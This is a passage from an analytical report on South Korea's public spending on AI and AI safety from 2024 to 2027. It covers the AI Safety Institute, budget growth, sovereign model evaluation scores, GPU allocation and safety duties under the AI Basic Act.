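New safety projects started in 2024 even as the government reduced older research grants. In *2024년도 실감콘텐츠핵심기술개발사업(한계도전R&D프로젝트) 신규 RFP*, an official call for proposals, the government offered 1 billion won in the first year and 4 billion over four years for a deepfake detector that keeps adapting as deepfakes improve. The stated purpose was to prevent social harm from generative AI. Three other projects in the same call, on low-power chips, brain-computer interfaces and drug detection, each had 1 billion won for 2024 and 4.6 billion in total.

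The most visible addition was the Korean AI Safety Institute. President Yoon promoted the plan in May 2024 at the AI Seoul Summit, an international AI safety meeting that South Korea co-hosted. Officials were still discussing how to secure the institute's budget, according to Asia Business Daily's *Korea to Launch AI Safety Research Institute Within the Year*. Science minister Lee Jong-ho then said the institute would open at ETRI, according to Daum's *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI* (2024). In October the ministry confirmed that the institute would open in November with an office in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul, Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November* reported.

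It opened on 27 November 2024 with eight people on secondment from ETRI. The plan was to have 18 by January 2025 and eventually about 30, compared with about 130 at the British institute, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. Kim, the director, described the institute as a partner for companies and said that it would not be a regulator. A consortium of 24 companies, universities and research bodies started on the same day. (Growth has been slow on the technical side: in September 2026 only six people were doing technical evaluations, according to 이데일리's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (2026).)

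These accounts don't include the institute's first budget, but its staff numbers put a rough upper limit on its wage bill. British salaries reportedly reached 200 million won a year. At that rate, eight people would have cost about 150 million won for the five weeks left in 2024, and 30 people would cost about 6 billion won for a full year. These estimates exclude premises and computing.

ETRI probably paid the first eight, since they were its own employees on secondment, so the opening added less to safety research than it might seem, at least in 2024. If the eight had already been working on AI safety, the institute initially gave existing work a new name and an official role. If they came from other fields, ETRI moved staff into safety research while its own funding was under pressure. Kim also said that the government had already allocated money for responses to deepfakes in 2025, and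 that the institute would carry out the related safety evaluations. Neither the amount nor the split between the institute and other bodies is given.

### Three explanations

The cut may have set Korean safety research back, and the evidence for this is strong but general. Nearly all the science ministry's continuing projects lost money, the institutes planned much less AI research, and the small grants disappeared. Trustworthiness projects would have needed special protection to escape all of this. The evidence lacks a named project with a planned amount, a lower actual amount and some account of the work its researchers dropped.

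Another possibility is that AI's priority status protected the field. State spending on AI research rose in 2024, and Daum reported that the budget proposal raised spending on AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and digital platforms by a combined 22.2 percent. The deepfake project and the institute both fit this pattern. But the state institutes planned cuts to their AI research, so a growing total does not protect every existing project.

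The project counts also make it unlikely that every AI project at the science ministry escaped the cut. The ministry left only 779 of its continuing projects uncut in 2024, while all ministries together had 1,316 AI projects a year later. The comparison is loose because some of those 1,316 belonged to other ministries or started after the cut. Still, if all the science ministry's AI projects had been spared, they would have made up an implausibly large part of the 779, which also included any protected projects in the ministry's other priority fields.

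The remaining explanation is that there was too little safety research to cut. The ministry did class no spending as safety and trust in 2023, according to *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026), but it was funding the KAIST project that year. It had also funded a programme to lay the foundations for trustworthy AI, which produced a guide for developers, *2022 신뢰할 수 있는 인공지능 개발 안내서(안)* (과학기술정보통신부·한국정보통신기술협회, 2022). The zero most likely means the ministry had no separate budget category for safety, or counted such projects as general AI development.

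A weaker version of this explanation is more convincing. The field existed but was so small that even a severe cut would have removed little money in total. If ten projects the size of KAIST's had each lost a third of their funding, the loss would have been about 9 billion won, or about 0.25% of the 3.5 trillion won that continuing projects lost across the government. A loss of that size could still have seriously damaged a field with only a few specialised groups.

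The available evidence suggests that existing trustworthiness projects probably lost money, like most others, while AI's priority status helped new safety work to start. The projects from 2022 dealt largely with explanations, standards and the limits of a model's competence, while the traceable 2024 money went to deepfakes. More deepfake research would not replace a lost student or a cancelled experiment in explainable AI.

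To separate the explanations, someone would need the planned and actual funding for three groups of projects that were running in 2023: trustworthiness and safety, other AI, and research outside AI. The groups could then be compared by the share of their planned funding they received in 2024. If safety and other AI both received nearly everything while the rest of science lost a third, priority status protected them. If safety did as badly as research outside AI while other AI did well, the protection did not extend to safety. A short list of safety projects with a small combined budget would support the view that there was little to cut, whatever happened to each grant.

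The science ministry should already have most of these data, because its task force counted reductions project by project. A member of the Assembly could ask for the project titles and amounts at the next audit. Data on the small grants would require a separate request to the NRF, because a count of continuing projects would miss researchers who never received a new grant because their scheme disappeared.

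## How much AI spending grew from 2025 to 2027, and on what

AI spending across all ministries grew fivefold, from about 3.3 trillion won in the original 2025 budget to about 16.5 trillion won in the 2027 proposal, while the national research budget rose by a third. Research makes up about a quarter of the proposed AI money, and the largest single purchase is computing chips.

### AI budgets by year

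| Trillion won | Government-wide AI budget | Ministry AI budget | AI plus the three megaprojects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, enacted | 3.26 | not found | not found |
| 2025, after supplementary spending | 5.66 (worked out) | not found | not found |
| 2026, proposal | 10.14 | not found | not found |
| 2026, enacted | 9.93 | 5.1 | about 10.8 (worked out) |
| 2027, proposal | about 16.5 (worked out) | 9.42 | 21.3 |
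| 2027, enacted | not found | 9.4 | not found |

The growth rate for 2026 depends on which 2025 figure is used. The Assembly originally passed a 2025 budget of 3.2576 trillion won, according to 비즈한국's *Government-led AI Bubble?* (2025). Supplementary spending raised the total during the year. The Asia Business Daily (2025) reports that the 2026 proposal was 4.4832 trillion won above the amended 2025 budget, which implies an amended budget of about 5.66 trillion won.

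Officials describe the 2026 AI budget as three times the previous year's. That is correct for the original 2025 budget, but the increase over the amended 2025 budget was 76 percent. The 2027 budget is five times the original 2025 budget and a little under three times the amended one.

The Assembly changed these totals very little. For 2026 it cut 206.4 billion won, or 2 percent, after opposition parties objected to some projects. For 2027 it kept the ministry AI budget at 9.4 trillion won. It may have trimmed AI research across all ministries, from 4.1 trillion won in the proposal to 4.0 trillion in the final budget, though much of that difference could be rounding. The final government-wide total is probably still close to 16.5 trillion won.

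Spending on infrastructure grew fastest in 2026, from 255.9 billion won to about 2.5 trillion. It mainly pays for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train and run AI models. Spending on bringing AI into industry, public services and daily life rose from 552 billion to about 2.6 trillion, and spending on training AI specialists doubled to about 1.4 trillion. Technology development remained the largest category, at about 3 trillion won. That is about 1.8 times the 2025 amount of 1.66 trillion, although 비즈한국 describes it as more than double.

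### Why 2027 has three different totals

The 9.4 trillion won figure covers only the science ministry. The ministry's share is 57 percent, which implies about 16.5 trillion won for the whole government. The 21.3 trillion won figure is broader still. President Lee told the Assembly on 2 November 2026 that it covered "AI and the three megaprojects of semiconductors, physical AI and AI data centres" (quoted in Stan 2026, *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’*). Some reports shorten this to "the three megaprojects", which makes it look as if general AI spending is additional.

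The list of projects in Financial News' *Government to invest 12 trillion won in public AI* (2026) suggests what the 4.8 trillion won difference between 21.3 and 16.5 trillion pays for. It includes a new 2.6 trillion won account for the semiconductor industry, 1.5 trillion for a chip cluster in the southwest, and 610.8 billion to stabilise the electricity grid. The government also plans to put 500 billion won into the state power company and 250 billion into the state water company, since chip factories and data centres need a lot of electricity and water.

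These budget items and smaller ones for power lines, water supply, industrial land and a research facility for making trial chips add up to 5.9 trillion won, or 4.4 trillion if the money for the southwestern cluster comes out of the semiconductor account. The 4.8 trillion won gap falls between these sums, so the totals are consistent if the government counts most of this spending as industrial infrastructure rather than AI.

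The wider total also overstates the growth of AI spending. It rose by 97.2 percent, which implies a 2026 total of about 10.8 trillion won, 0.9 trillion more than that year's government-wide AI budget. The part outside AI therefore grew from roughly 0.9 to 4.8 trillion won, while AI spending rose by about two-thirds. Headlines about a near doubling describe combined spending on AI, chip factories and power supplies.

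At the exchange rate of late 2026, 21.3 trillion won is about $16 billion. English-language reports therefore include a $16 billion figure, which readers could also confuse with the 16.5 trillion won for AI alone.

### What the science ministry is buying

For 2026, the ministry divided its 5.1 trillion won among 192 projects, with 2.1 trillion going to high-performance computing. Digital Today reported that another 31 projects on software and model development shared 638.3 billion, about an eighth of the total. That sum included 66.7 billion won for *large action models*, which carry out tasks instead of only producing text, and 4 billion for next-generation generative AI.

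The ministry uses different categories in its 2027 proposal, but it also published 2026 amounts for those categories. The table below combines the figures from 장 and 서. The "other technology" row is what remains after subtracting chips, data and specialist training.

| Billion won | 2026 | 2027 proposal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-tier models and technology | 2,614.6 | 5,593.7 | +114% |
| of which GPUs | 2,084.1 | 3,850.0 | +85% |
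| of which data | 30.0 | 800.0 | 27 times as much |
| of which specialists in generative AI | none | 25.0 | new |
| of which other technology | 500.5 | 918.7 | +84% |
| AI services and adoption | 1,206.7 | 1,861.1 | +54% |
| Inclusive AI society | 974.4 | 1,170.7 | +20% |
| Three megaprojects, ministry's part | 298.1 | 795.6 | +167% |
| Total | 5,093.8 | 9,421.1 | +85% |

GPUs take up 41 percent of the ministry AI budget in both years. Spending on them nearly doubled, as did the rest of the budget. Data's share grew the most, from 0.6 to 8.5 percent.

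South Korea plans to spend more on GPUs in 2027 but obtain fewer of them, with 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin generation compared with 15,000 GPUs in the 2026 plan. If each year's budget line covers that year's whole order, the cost per chip rises from about 139 million won to 385 million won (roughly $290,000), probably including servers and other equipment. Newer chips also do more work, so the number of chips is a poor measure of how much computing power the country gains.

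The ministry plans to start on a top-level model before the new chips arrive, using 7,000 GPUs it already has and 8,000 rented from companies, universities and research institutes.

The "other technology" row covers most of the ministry's work on new AI methods, including small low-power models, agents that act without step-by-step instructions, and the AI safety line. The row also appears to include several new cybersecurity programmes. The ministry wants 50 billion won for data and other resources to train security AI, 55 billion for a defence system called the AI Cyber Shield Dome, and 70 billion to help smaller companies deal with AI-enabled attacks. If all of these belong in the row, cybersecurity accounts for more than two-fifths of its growth, and the rest of the row grows by about 48 percent.

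Most spending on services and adoption goes to organisations that will use AI in their work. Funding for research on AI for industry in four regions rises from 177 billion to 334.5 billion won. This includes robotics and biotechnology around Daegu and precision manufacturing in the southeast. Consortia led by Kakao, SK Telecom and KT will run AI for Everyone, the free national chatbot service. The ministry expects the 250 billion won for the service to support 10 million users a day.

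The "inclusive AI society" category is largely education spending. The number of AI-focused universities is due to rise from 18 to 67 and their combined funding from 118 billion to 185 billion won, so the average per university would fall from 6.6 billion to 2.8 billion won. Support for outstanding young AI researchers grows from 34 billion to 54 billion won.

The ministry's new budget lines for the megaprojects include 115.5 billion won for data-centre equipment and cloud technology, 90 billion won for complete systems built around Korean AI chips, and 55 billion won for core physical AI technology, according to Money Today.

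### Where the frontier model programme fits

In September 2026 the government announced 4.7 trillion won for a Korean model that could compete with the world's best. The table above already includes this money. *총지출 820.9조원, 12.8% ↑…미래대응기금 162조원 신설* (김, 2026) describes it as support through 10,000 GPUs, data and specialists. The three matching budget lines are 3.85 trillion, 800 billion and 25 billion won, totaling 4.675 trillion. *과기부 내년 예산 29.6조원 역대 최대…AI 예산 9.4조로 84% 급증* (강, 2026) places all three within the 5.6 trillion won for top-tier models and technology.

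Adding the 4.7 trillion won programme to either the 21.3 trillion total or the ministry's 9.4 trillion would count it twice. Financial News lists the same chips and data among the projects that the 21.3 trillion pays for, and The Korea Herald's *Science ministry to inject $3.49 bl for AI model* (2026) reports that the programme is part of the 9.4 trillion. Stan, however, calls the 4.7 trillion "separate" from the 21.3 trillion.

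The final 2027 budget gives the programme 4.6 trillion won, according to 박. If this figure and the 4.675 trillion figure are both rounded normally, the Assembly cut at least 25 billion won from the programme. The ministry may instead have dropped the last digits of 4.675, in which case the amount did not change. Either way, the 4.6 trillion won falls within the ministry's AI budget of 9.4 trillion won.

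Chips make up 82 percent of the proposed programme's budget and data 17 percent. The data money should buy about a trillion *tokens*, the words and word fragments a language model learns from, at 0.8 won each. Only half a percent goes to specialists. The companies that build the model will presumably pay most of their own engineers, while the state provides equipment and material they could not afford. A week after the cabinet approved the money, a ministry official told reporters that the project's exact details were still undecided. The ministry was also considering how to connect it with the existing sovereign model project.

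### Why spending rose

President Lee, who took office in June 2025, had promised to build an "AI superhighway" and make South Korea one of the world's three leading AI powers. The 2026 proposal listed all 10.1 trillion won of its AI spending under the top-three goal. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon also argues that the country needs its own frontier model to avoid becoming dependent on others as competition between the United States and China intensifies.

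The government also expects AI to help the wider economy. In June 2026, it presented the three megaprojects as a way to raise South Korea's potential growth rate, the pace the economy can sustain without pushing up inflation. That rate is around 1 percent, and the working-age population is shrinking.

The change of government explains only part of the growth. President Yoon's government had protected AI while it cut other research in 2024. Supplementary spending added about 2.4 trillion won for AI during 2025, and some of it may date from before Lee took office. The 2026 budget added another 4.3 trillion won to the amended 2025 budget, but the new government had not controlled its preparation from the beginning. The 2027 budget is in effect the first that the new government led from the start (김, 2026, *과기정통부 역대 최대 규모 2027년 예산안 발표*).

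Money from the chip boom arrived later. Corporate tax receipts from Samsung and other Korean firms are rising, as are income tax receipts, and the government cites semiconductors as the main reason for the extra revenue. It expects total revenue of 880.8 trillion won in 2027, more than 200 trillion above 2026, according to Jun. Even with spending up 12.8 percent, the government forecast that its deficit would fall from 3.9 percent of GDP in 2026 to 0.1 percent in 2027.

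The deficit figures suggest that politics drove the first large increase in AI spending and that tax revenue made the second affordable. The government tripled the original AI budget for 2026 while still planning to borrow heavily. In 2027 it could add another 6.6 trillion won for AI while borrowing much less. It also says it saved 38.6 trillion won by cutting other programmes and closing about 2,100 of them.

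The Future Fund receives tax revenue above the trend of the past ten years, and the government estimated this excess at 162.3 trillion won for 2027. It planned to spend 45.4 trillion on projects, use 12.5 trillion to reduce borrowing and save the remaining 104.4 trillion. The Assembly cut the project spending to 39 trillion (조, 2026, *2년 연속 시한 지킨 825조원 예산안…여야 '자평' 속 혁신당 '밀실 심사'*).

The science ministry receives 8.3 trillion won from the fund, but its total budget grows by only 5.9 trillion won. Its money from other sources therefore falls from 23.8 trillion to 21.4 trillion won, most likely because the government moved some existing programmes into the fund. The main opposition party, the People Power Party, says that 61 of the fund's projects, worth 18.3 trillion won across all ministries, are old programmes with new names.

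This makes part of the science ministry's budget dependent on a boom that may not last. The National Assembly Budget Office, which analyses spending for lawmakers, predicts no extra revenue for the fund from 2029. It also found that 46.7 percent of the fund's project spending goes to programmes that need money every year. The opposition wanted to use the 104.4 trillion won in savings to reduce borrowing, according to *혈세낭비 158개 사업 대수술"⋯국힘, '821조 예산안'에 메스'* (김, 2026). Before the party set out this plan, Lee said in his budget speech on 2 November that the savings would help the government avoid spending cuts in a downturn and hold down new borrowing.

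The savings could cover the fund's projects for two or three years at the 2027 rate, if the government does not need them elsewhere. AI chips are partly a one-off purchase, so spending on them can fall without stopping a programme. Spending on electricity, maintenance and researchers' pay continues after the chips arrive.

### Objections to how the money is spent

South Korea normally requires a preliminary feasibility study before it commits to a large public project. The study examines whether the project is worth its cost. For 2026 the government exempted 20 new projects, and 14 of them involved AI. 비즈한국 describes four:

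| Project | Total cost, billion won | 2026 budget, billion won |
|---|---|---|
| AI-based local power grids | 1,002.9 | 119.6 |
| Large action models | about 1,000 | 40 |
| Software platform for physical AI | about 1,000 | 40 |
| AI chips for use inside devices | 997.3 | 185 |

The four projects cost 384.6 billion won in 2026 but about 4 trillion won over their lifetimes, so an annual AI total shows only a small part of what the government has committed to. Digital Today reported a higher 2026 figure for large action models, 66.7 billion won. 비즈한국 reported that most of the exempted AI projects had no detailed business plan or demand survey. The power-grid project could also meet local resistance, and the plan for large action models did not settle how Korean and foreign companies would share the resulting intellectual property.

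The Budget Office objected to the grounds for some exemptions. Projects that mainly support industry or farming were exempt from a study because the budget system classifies them as telecommunications. The office wanted the government to study them like any other large project.

Exemptions from preliminary feasibility studies became more common in the 2027 proposal, although the available total covers every field, not only AI. Exempt projects will cost 138 trillion won over their lifetimes, and 110 trillion of that belongs to the Future Fund, according to 이데일리's *내년 예타면제 사업, 미래대응기금에 80% 몰려* (2026). If an exempt project grows later, no procedure requires the government to check its value again.

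The government answers its critics by saying it has to move quickly. It now reviews research projects worth at least 100 billion won in about three months, down from about two years under the old feasibility study, so that it can invest in a technology when the country needs it, as 정 reported. A two-year study could approve AI chips that were already out of date. But the critics have a good case here, because even a fast review needs a plan to examine, and the government asked for 4.7 trillion won for a frontier model before it had settled how the project would work.

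Several ministries also run similar programmes. The Budget Office warned that the ten ministries and agencies behind AX Sprint, a 600 billion won commercialisation scheme, managed the same kind of work separately and applied different rules on feasibility studies. A company with a medical product could seek support from either the health ministry or the food and drug safety ministry. The office also questioned overlapping public data programmes and a plan for a national artificial general intelligence institute with no organisational structure or cost estimate.

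A smaller example in the 2027 proposal was a team the science ministry set up in July 2026 to build public AI services itself instead of hiring contractors. The Budget Office thought these services closely resembled the public agents in AI for Everyone, and the interior ministry already runs another AI assistant with Naver and Kakao. The team wanted 26 specialists but expected to appoint only seven, according to *"개발자도 안 뽑히고 사업도 중복"…야당, AI혁신추진단 내년 예산 전액 삭감 추진* (서, 2026). Most of the posts paid less than 100 million won a year, while AI staff at large companies can earn 200 million with bonuses.

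The government says an in-house team will improve public services and make administration more efficient. Opposition lawmakers demanded that the Assembly cut the team's entire 6.8 billion won budget. That is less than a thousandth of the ministry AI budget, so cutting it would have saved little. AX Sprint matters more because it accounts for 6 percent of all government AI spending in 2026.

Software companies complain that they receive little of the money. In 2026 the ministry's 31 software and model projects together received less than a third of what it spent on computing. After the 2027 vote, Chae Hyo-geun of the Korean IT services industry association said that software firms would notice no difference between the final budget and the September proposal. 김 (2026) reported in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요* that others feared pressure for quick results would favour large companies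 and institutes.

Ko Byung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, suggested that the government buy commercial Korean AI services instead of developing public chatbots, because a first sale to the state helps a young company win other customers. Ko also suggested that the government reserve some of its GPUs for small companies and university laboratories, and publish the sharing rules early. Kim Kee-eung, a professor at KAIST, worried that the effort to catch up with foreign models would leave too little for young researchers working on new methods.

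Supporters of the chip purchases reply that no Korean company can afford enough computing to train a frontier model alone. This is a reasonable argument for buying GPUs, but it doesn't settle who should use them. Much of the purchase price will go to Nvidia whoever uses them. Some of the 3.85 trillion won will support a wide range of research if universities and small firms get a fair share of the GPUs, but the money will mostly subsidize a few large companies' models if those companies get nearly all of them.

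The ministry has broadened its spending since 2026, with more for data, training and regional projects. When reporters asked whether AI was crowding out basic science, the vice minister, Gu Hyuk-chae, said that funding for basic research was still rising and that other large programmes covered fields such as fusion and quantum technology. The final 2027 budget raises the ministry's basic research funding by about 7 percent, from 2.7 to 2.9 trillion won, and AI funding by 85 percent.

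Outsiders will struggle to learn why the Assembly accepted or changed particular AI projects. Kim Joon-hyung, floor leader of the smaller Rebuilding Korea Party, complained that lawmakers had sent disputed items to an informal group that keeps no minutes, and that the leaders of the two main parties had then settled the budget in private.

Some AI budgets also went unspent for months. The courts had 10.8 billion won for two AI projects in 2026 and had spent none of it by the end of September, according to *법원 AI 예산 108억원 편성하고도 집행 0원* (최, 2026). For one project, to help judges search case records, they had spent only 12.3 percent of the 2025 budget that year and used most of the rest in the first half of 2026. They had not yet chosen a contractor for the other project, on sentencing. The courts still asked for another 6.8 billion won for 2027.

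## Looking for safety work inside the model and computing programmes

A company that builds a language model with state money also has to test it, and some of that testing is safety work. If the ministry records the whole grant as model development, a count based on budget line names won't include that work. Part of the performance and infrastructure budget may therefore pay for safety.

The first place to look for safety work is the programme's rules, which may include it in the conditions of a grant or the scores that decide who keeps it. The next step is to find out who does the testing and who pays them, since an agency may run the tests on its own budget. A published result is good evidence that the work took place. The cost is hardest to find. It would appear in a team's spending plan or the tester's accounts, as staff time, computing hours or a contract with an outside firm.

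### How the sovereign model project chooses its teams

The sovereign model project, shortened in Korean to Dokpamo, is a competition to build *foundation models*, large general-purpose systems that companies can adapt for many products. The government planned to invest about 530 billion won in it by 2027, according to *이재명 정부의 인공지능(AI) 진흥 정책*, a policy paper by 장지연 of the Korea Labor Institute. The main support is access to GPUs, which the ministry concentrates on fewer teams after each evaluation.

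Five groups of companies entered, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. In January 2026 the ministry dropped Naver Cloud and NC AI and said it would recruit one new team (*Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*, The Korea Times, 2026). Digital Today reported that Naver Cloud's benchmark scores were high enough for it to continue, but its model failed the project's independence criteria. Motif Technologies, a startup, took the open place.

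The second evaluation ended on 18 August 2026. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage advanced, and Motif was eliminated after one round. The ministry promised the remaining teams more of Nvidia's B200 chips and said it was discussing a new kind of support with other ministries, according to 안's *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지⋯"격차 미세⋯고성능 GPU 확대 계획"(상보)* (2026). The Asia Business Daily's *Motif Scores High on AAII Benchmark but Eliminated in Second Evaluation* put the increased support at 1,000 chips for the three teams.

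A third evaluation, expected in early 2027, should reduce the field to two. 서 reported that the ministry would then probably connect the project with the frontier model programme. Critics had complained that a knockout competition takes too long and spreads chips thinly in its early rounds. By August, ministry officials shared some of these doubts and were considering putting everything into one large model, according to Money Today's *Second round of the extended match... Concerns over falling behind global models* (2026).

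The ministry also resets the project's goals every six months because AI develops so quickly, and it negotiates the scoring with the teams each time. After the first round, it responded to criticism by raising the points for independence and usability from 10 to 15. The weight given to safety could rise or fall in the same way.

### What the second evaluation scored

| Part of the evaluation | Points | What it measured | Safety content |
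|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 25 | Nine tests of reasoning, coding, science and office tasks | One test partly covers invented facts |
| NIA benchmark | 15 | Eight areas, including mathematics and Korean | Safety, social safety and reliability |
| Ten outside experts | 35 | Strategy, results, plans and wider benefits | No scored item |
| 49 heads of AI startups | 15 | Usability | No scored item |
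| 185 members of the public | 10 | Usability | No scored item |

The index in the top row comes from Artificial Analysis, a testing firm that the ministry commissioned. Its nine tests, as 서 described them, almost all measure ability. The exception, AA-Omniscience, checks whether a model's facts are right and whether it makes things up when it does not know an answer.

The experts also checked that each model met a minimum standard of independence on technical, policy and ethical grounds, according to Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* (2026). The standard concerns whether a team developed its own model, so the "ethical" part is not a safety check.

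This leaves the benchmark from NIA, the state's data and digital infrastructure agency. *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round* (Kim, 2026) lists the benchmark's eight areas as mathematics, general knowledge, long texts, task execution, Korean, reliability, safety and social safety. An earlier ministry explanation, reported in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* (서, 2026), listed seven and left out social safety. Eight is probably correct, because every team's raw total was above 700, the maximum for seven areas of 100 points each.

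Neither account gives the weight of each area. If all eight counted equally, safety and social safety together were worth 3.75 of the evaluation's 100 points, or 5.6 with reliability. But some areas probably counted for more than others. Upstage had a higher raw total than SK Telecom (732.4 against 728.7) but a lower score after NIA converted the totals to a 15-point scale (13.3 against 13.4), and a simple conversion would have kept the two companies in the same order.

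Safety had little influence on who advanced, whatever its exact weight. SK Telecom finished with 70.6 points, Upstage with 69.9, LG AI Research with 69.0 and Motif with 65.8. Motif received 12.7 of NIA's 15 points, and a perfect score would have raised its total to 68.1, still below LG AI Research. At equal weights, SK Telecom and Upstage could have scored zero on both safety areas and still finished ahead of Motif, although LG AI Research would have been close to elimination with the same zeros.

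The best and worst teams' NIA scores were also only 0.7 points apart, compared with 2.4 points in the expert evaluation and 5.0 in the user ratings. Either the four models were about equally safe, or the test was too easy to reveal differences between them. Kim reports that LG AI Research did relatively well on safety but gives no safety score.

The ministry at first withheld the scores, then named the top-scoring team in each part on 20 August. It released the full results on 27 August, after Motif asked for them and the other teams agreed.

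The scoring weight cannot be converted into an amount of money. Taking 3.75 percent of the project's 530 billion won gives about 20 billion, but a team might spend more or far less than that on safety. Running a benchmark costs little compared with training a model. Changing a model so that it passes would cost more than running the benchmark, but the evaluation results do not separate that work from the rest of development.

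### Tests by the Korean AI Safety Institute

The published scoring gives the Korean AI Safety Institute no role. According to 정 (2026), in *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*, the institute tests recent Korean and foreign models for cybersecurity and national security risks, and for harmful actions that agents take on their own. These tests differ from checking whether a chatbot gives offensive answers, and a model could do well on one kind and badly on the other.

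The institute may have tested some of the sovereign models without outsiders knowing. It had kept its model evaluations private since it opened and decided only in June 2026 to release them gradually, according to 이나연 (2026), in *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로*. The new policy covers major Korean and foreign models, including open-source ones.

The science ministry had published one result before then. In December 2025 it announced that Kakao's model Kanana Essence 1.5 had scored higher on several safety benchmarks than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025). Both foreign models dated from 2024, so the comparison was undemanding. Kakao does not lead any of the sovereign project's teams. The result shows that the state can test a Korean model and publish the outcome, but it does not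 count as safety work within the project.

### Who gets the government's GPUs

Safety's share of computing support is also hard to identify, because the same chips can train a model or test one for dangerous behaviour. A safety researcher with free access to 100 GPUs receives valuable state support even if it doesn't appear in any budget line.

The government distributes GPUs to companies, universities and research institutes, but is still preparing its overall rules for allocating them. In February 2026, its action plan for 2026 to 2028, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (National AI Strategy Committee and science ministry, 2026), set a target of at least 50,000 advanced GPUs by the end of 2028. The plan gave the ministry until June 2026 to survey the country's existing GPUs. The ministry was already buying thousands more, but had until the end of the year to decide how to allocate all the GPUs the government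 has obtained.

The plan mentions particular users. The ministry is to prepare for training large models, including the government's own frontier project. Scientists who use AI in their research are to get dedicated GPUs and a system for sharing chips between institutes. Regional companies, startups and researchers should have access to state-led data centres through cloud services. The plan also includes vouchers for small manufacturers, public health centres and hospitals.

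These computing recommendations reserve no share for safety researchers or the Korean AI Safety Institute. The rules of an individual call for applications, or the allocation plan due at the end of 2026, could still include one. University safety groups can presumably apply as researchers, but they would compete with everyone else who needs chips.

Reserving a small share of the chips for safety work would be worth a lot. One percent of the 3.85 trillion won proposed for chips in 2027 is 38.5 billion won, about two and a half times the 15.2 billion won line for AI safety technology. Because chips last for several years, a fairer comparison spreads that amount over five years, which gives 7.7 billion won a year, or about half the safety line. A count of safety support should therefore include GPU hours as well as won.

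### Safety tasks in the action plan

The plan contains 99 tasks and 326 recommendations, each with a lead body and usually a deadline. The science ministry leads 121 of the recommendations, and the National Intelligence Service leads 10. About four-fifths of the recommendations are due in 2026. The table lists the clearest safety recommendations among the tasks on computing, data and security.

| Task | Lead body | Deadline | Amount in won |
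|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous checks of independently developed Korean models | Science ministry | End of 2026 | None |
| Measures against AI agents and robots that malfunction, misuse their permissions or leak data | Science ministry and privacy commission | End of 2026 | None |
| Red-teaming for safety and privacy in the public sector | National Intelligence Service | June 2027 | None |
| Plan for better detection of deepfakes and false information | National Intelligence Service | June 2026 | None |
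| Protection against data leaks from high-impact AI trained on personal information | Privacy commission | End of 2027 | None |
| Preparation for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats involving AI | National Intelligence Service | None | None |

The continuous checks come closest to safety testing inside the sovereign model project, because they would cover Korean models before and after release. But the plan lists them under cybersecurity, next to a new centre where companies share information about attacks. The ministry could meet the deadline with a system that tests for ways to hack a model but does little to test whether the model could help a user cause harm.

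The public-sector red-teaming has a broader purpose. The intelligence service is to build it with private security firms and *white-hat hackers*, people who break into systems with permission to find weaknesses. The plan also calls for a permanent site for simulated attacks. Spending on this work may be hard to trace because an intelligence agency leads it. The plan says only that the agency's AI security activities and budget will follow legal procedures, including reports to the National Assembly.

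The same group of recommendations contains one spending target, which is much larger than any safety line but much vaguer. The science ministry is to raise investment in next-generation security technology to about 3 percent of the total research budget by the end of 2030. If that means the national research budget, it would be about 1.2 trillion won at the 2027 level. The target covers security built into AI models and systems, AI that detects attacks, and encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Only the work on securing AI models themselves clearly counts as AI safety, and the target sets no amount for it. Counting the whole target would make the safety budget look much larger than it is.

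A deadline and a responsible ministry still help, because members of the Assembly can ask in January 2027 whether the science ministry has built its system of continuous checks. But without a budget figure, they cannot tell whether the ministry gave the job to a team of thirty or added it to the duties of two people. The plan names the budget ministry as a partner for emergency help to small companies after AI-enabled attacks, but not for any task in the table.

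Under the plan, the science ministry is to establish a national superintelligence research institute by the end of 2026 to develop artificial general intelligence and other advanced AI. The recommendation calls for top researchers, money, independence and new legislation, but not for safety research, although the institute is the plan's most direct attempt to build powerful AI.

### Safety costs under the AI Basic Act

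Some safety spending will never appear in the state budget because the law makes companies pay for it. The AI Basic Act (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026) has a ten-article chapter on ethics and trustworthiness. Article 32 requires companies to ensure the safety of AI systems trained with more than a set amount of computation, so the cost falls on the largest developers. They must identify and reduce risks over a system's lifetime and monitor for safety incidents.

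To comply, a developer has to pay staff, use its own computing time for tests or hire an outside tester. Companies already sell such services. Selectstar, a Korean company that 정 visited, designs tests for clients' AI services and runs red-teaming to find weaknesses. If a bank hires a firm like this to test its chatbot, the expense appears in the bank's accounts, not the government's. Other articles of the Act may add to private spending, including the provision on impact assessments and the duties for *high-impact* AI, the Act's term for systems used where mistakes can seriously affect people.

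Article 30, by contrast, provides for state support of verification and certification, in which an outside body confirms that a system meets a safety or trustworthiness standard. If the state pays part of a small company's certification fee, that part is public safety spending and the rest is private. The article does not set a yearly amount for this support, which depends on the budget.

The boundary between public and private spending is less clear for a team in the sovereign model project. If its model is large enough for Article 32 to apply and it uses government GPUs for its risk tests, the company has the legal duty, but the state pays for much of the work through the project. If the model is below the threshold, Article 32 doesn't apply, and the project's own rules matter more.

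Including private spending could make Korea's total effort look much better than the state budget suggests, but companies rarely publish the figures needed. A law that makes companies test their own products does not replace public research, because a company has good reason to fix a dangerous flaw in its model but less reason to pay for a better general method that its competitors can also use.

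### Does built-in safety need its own budget line?

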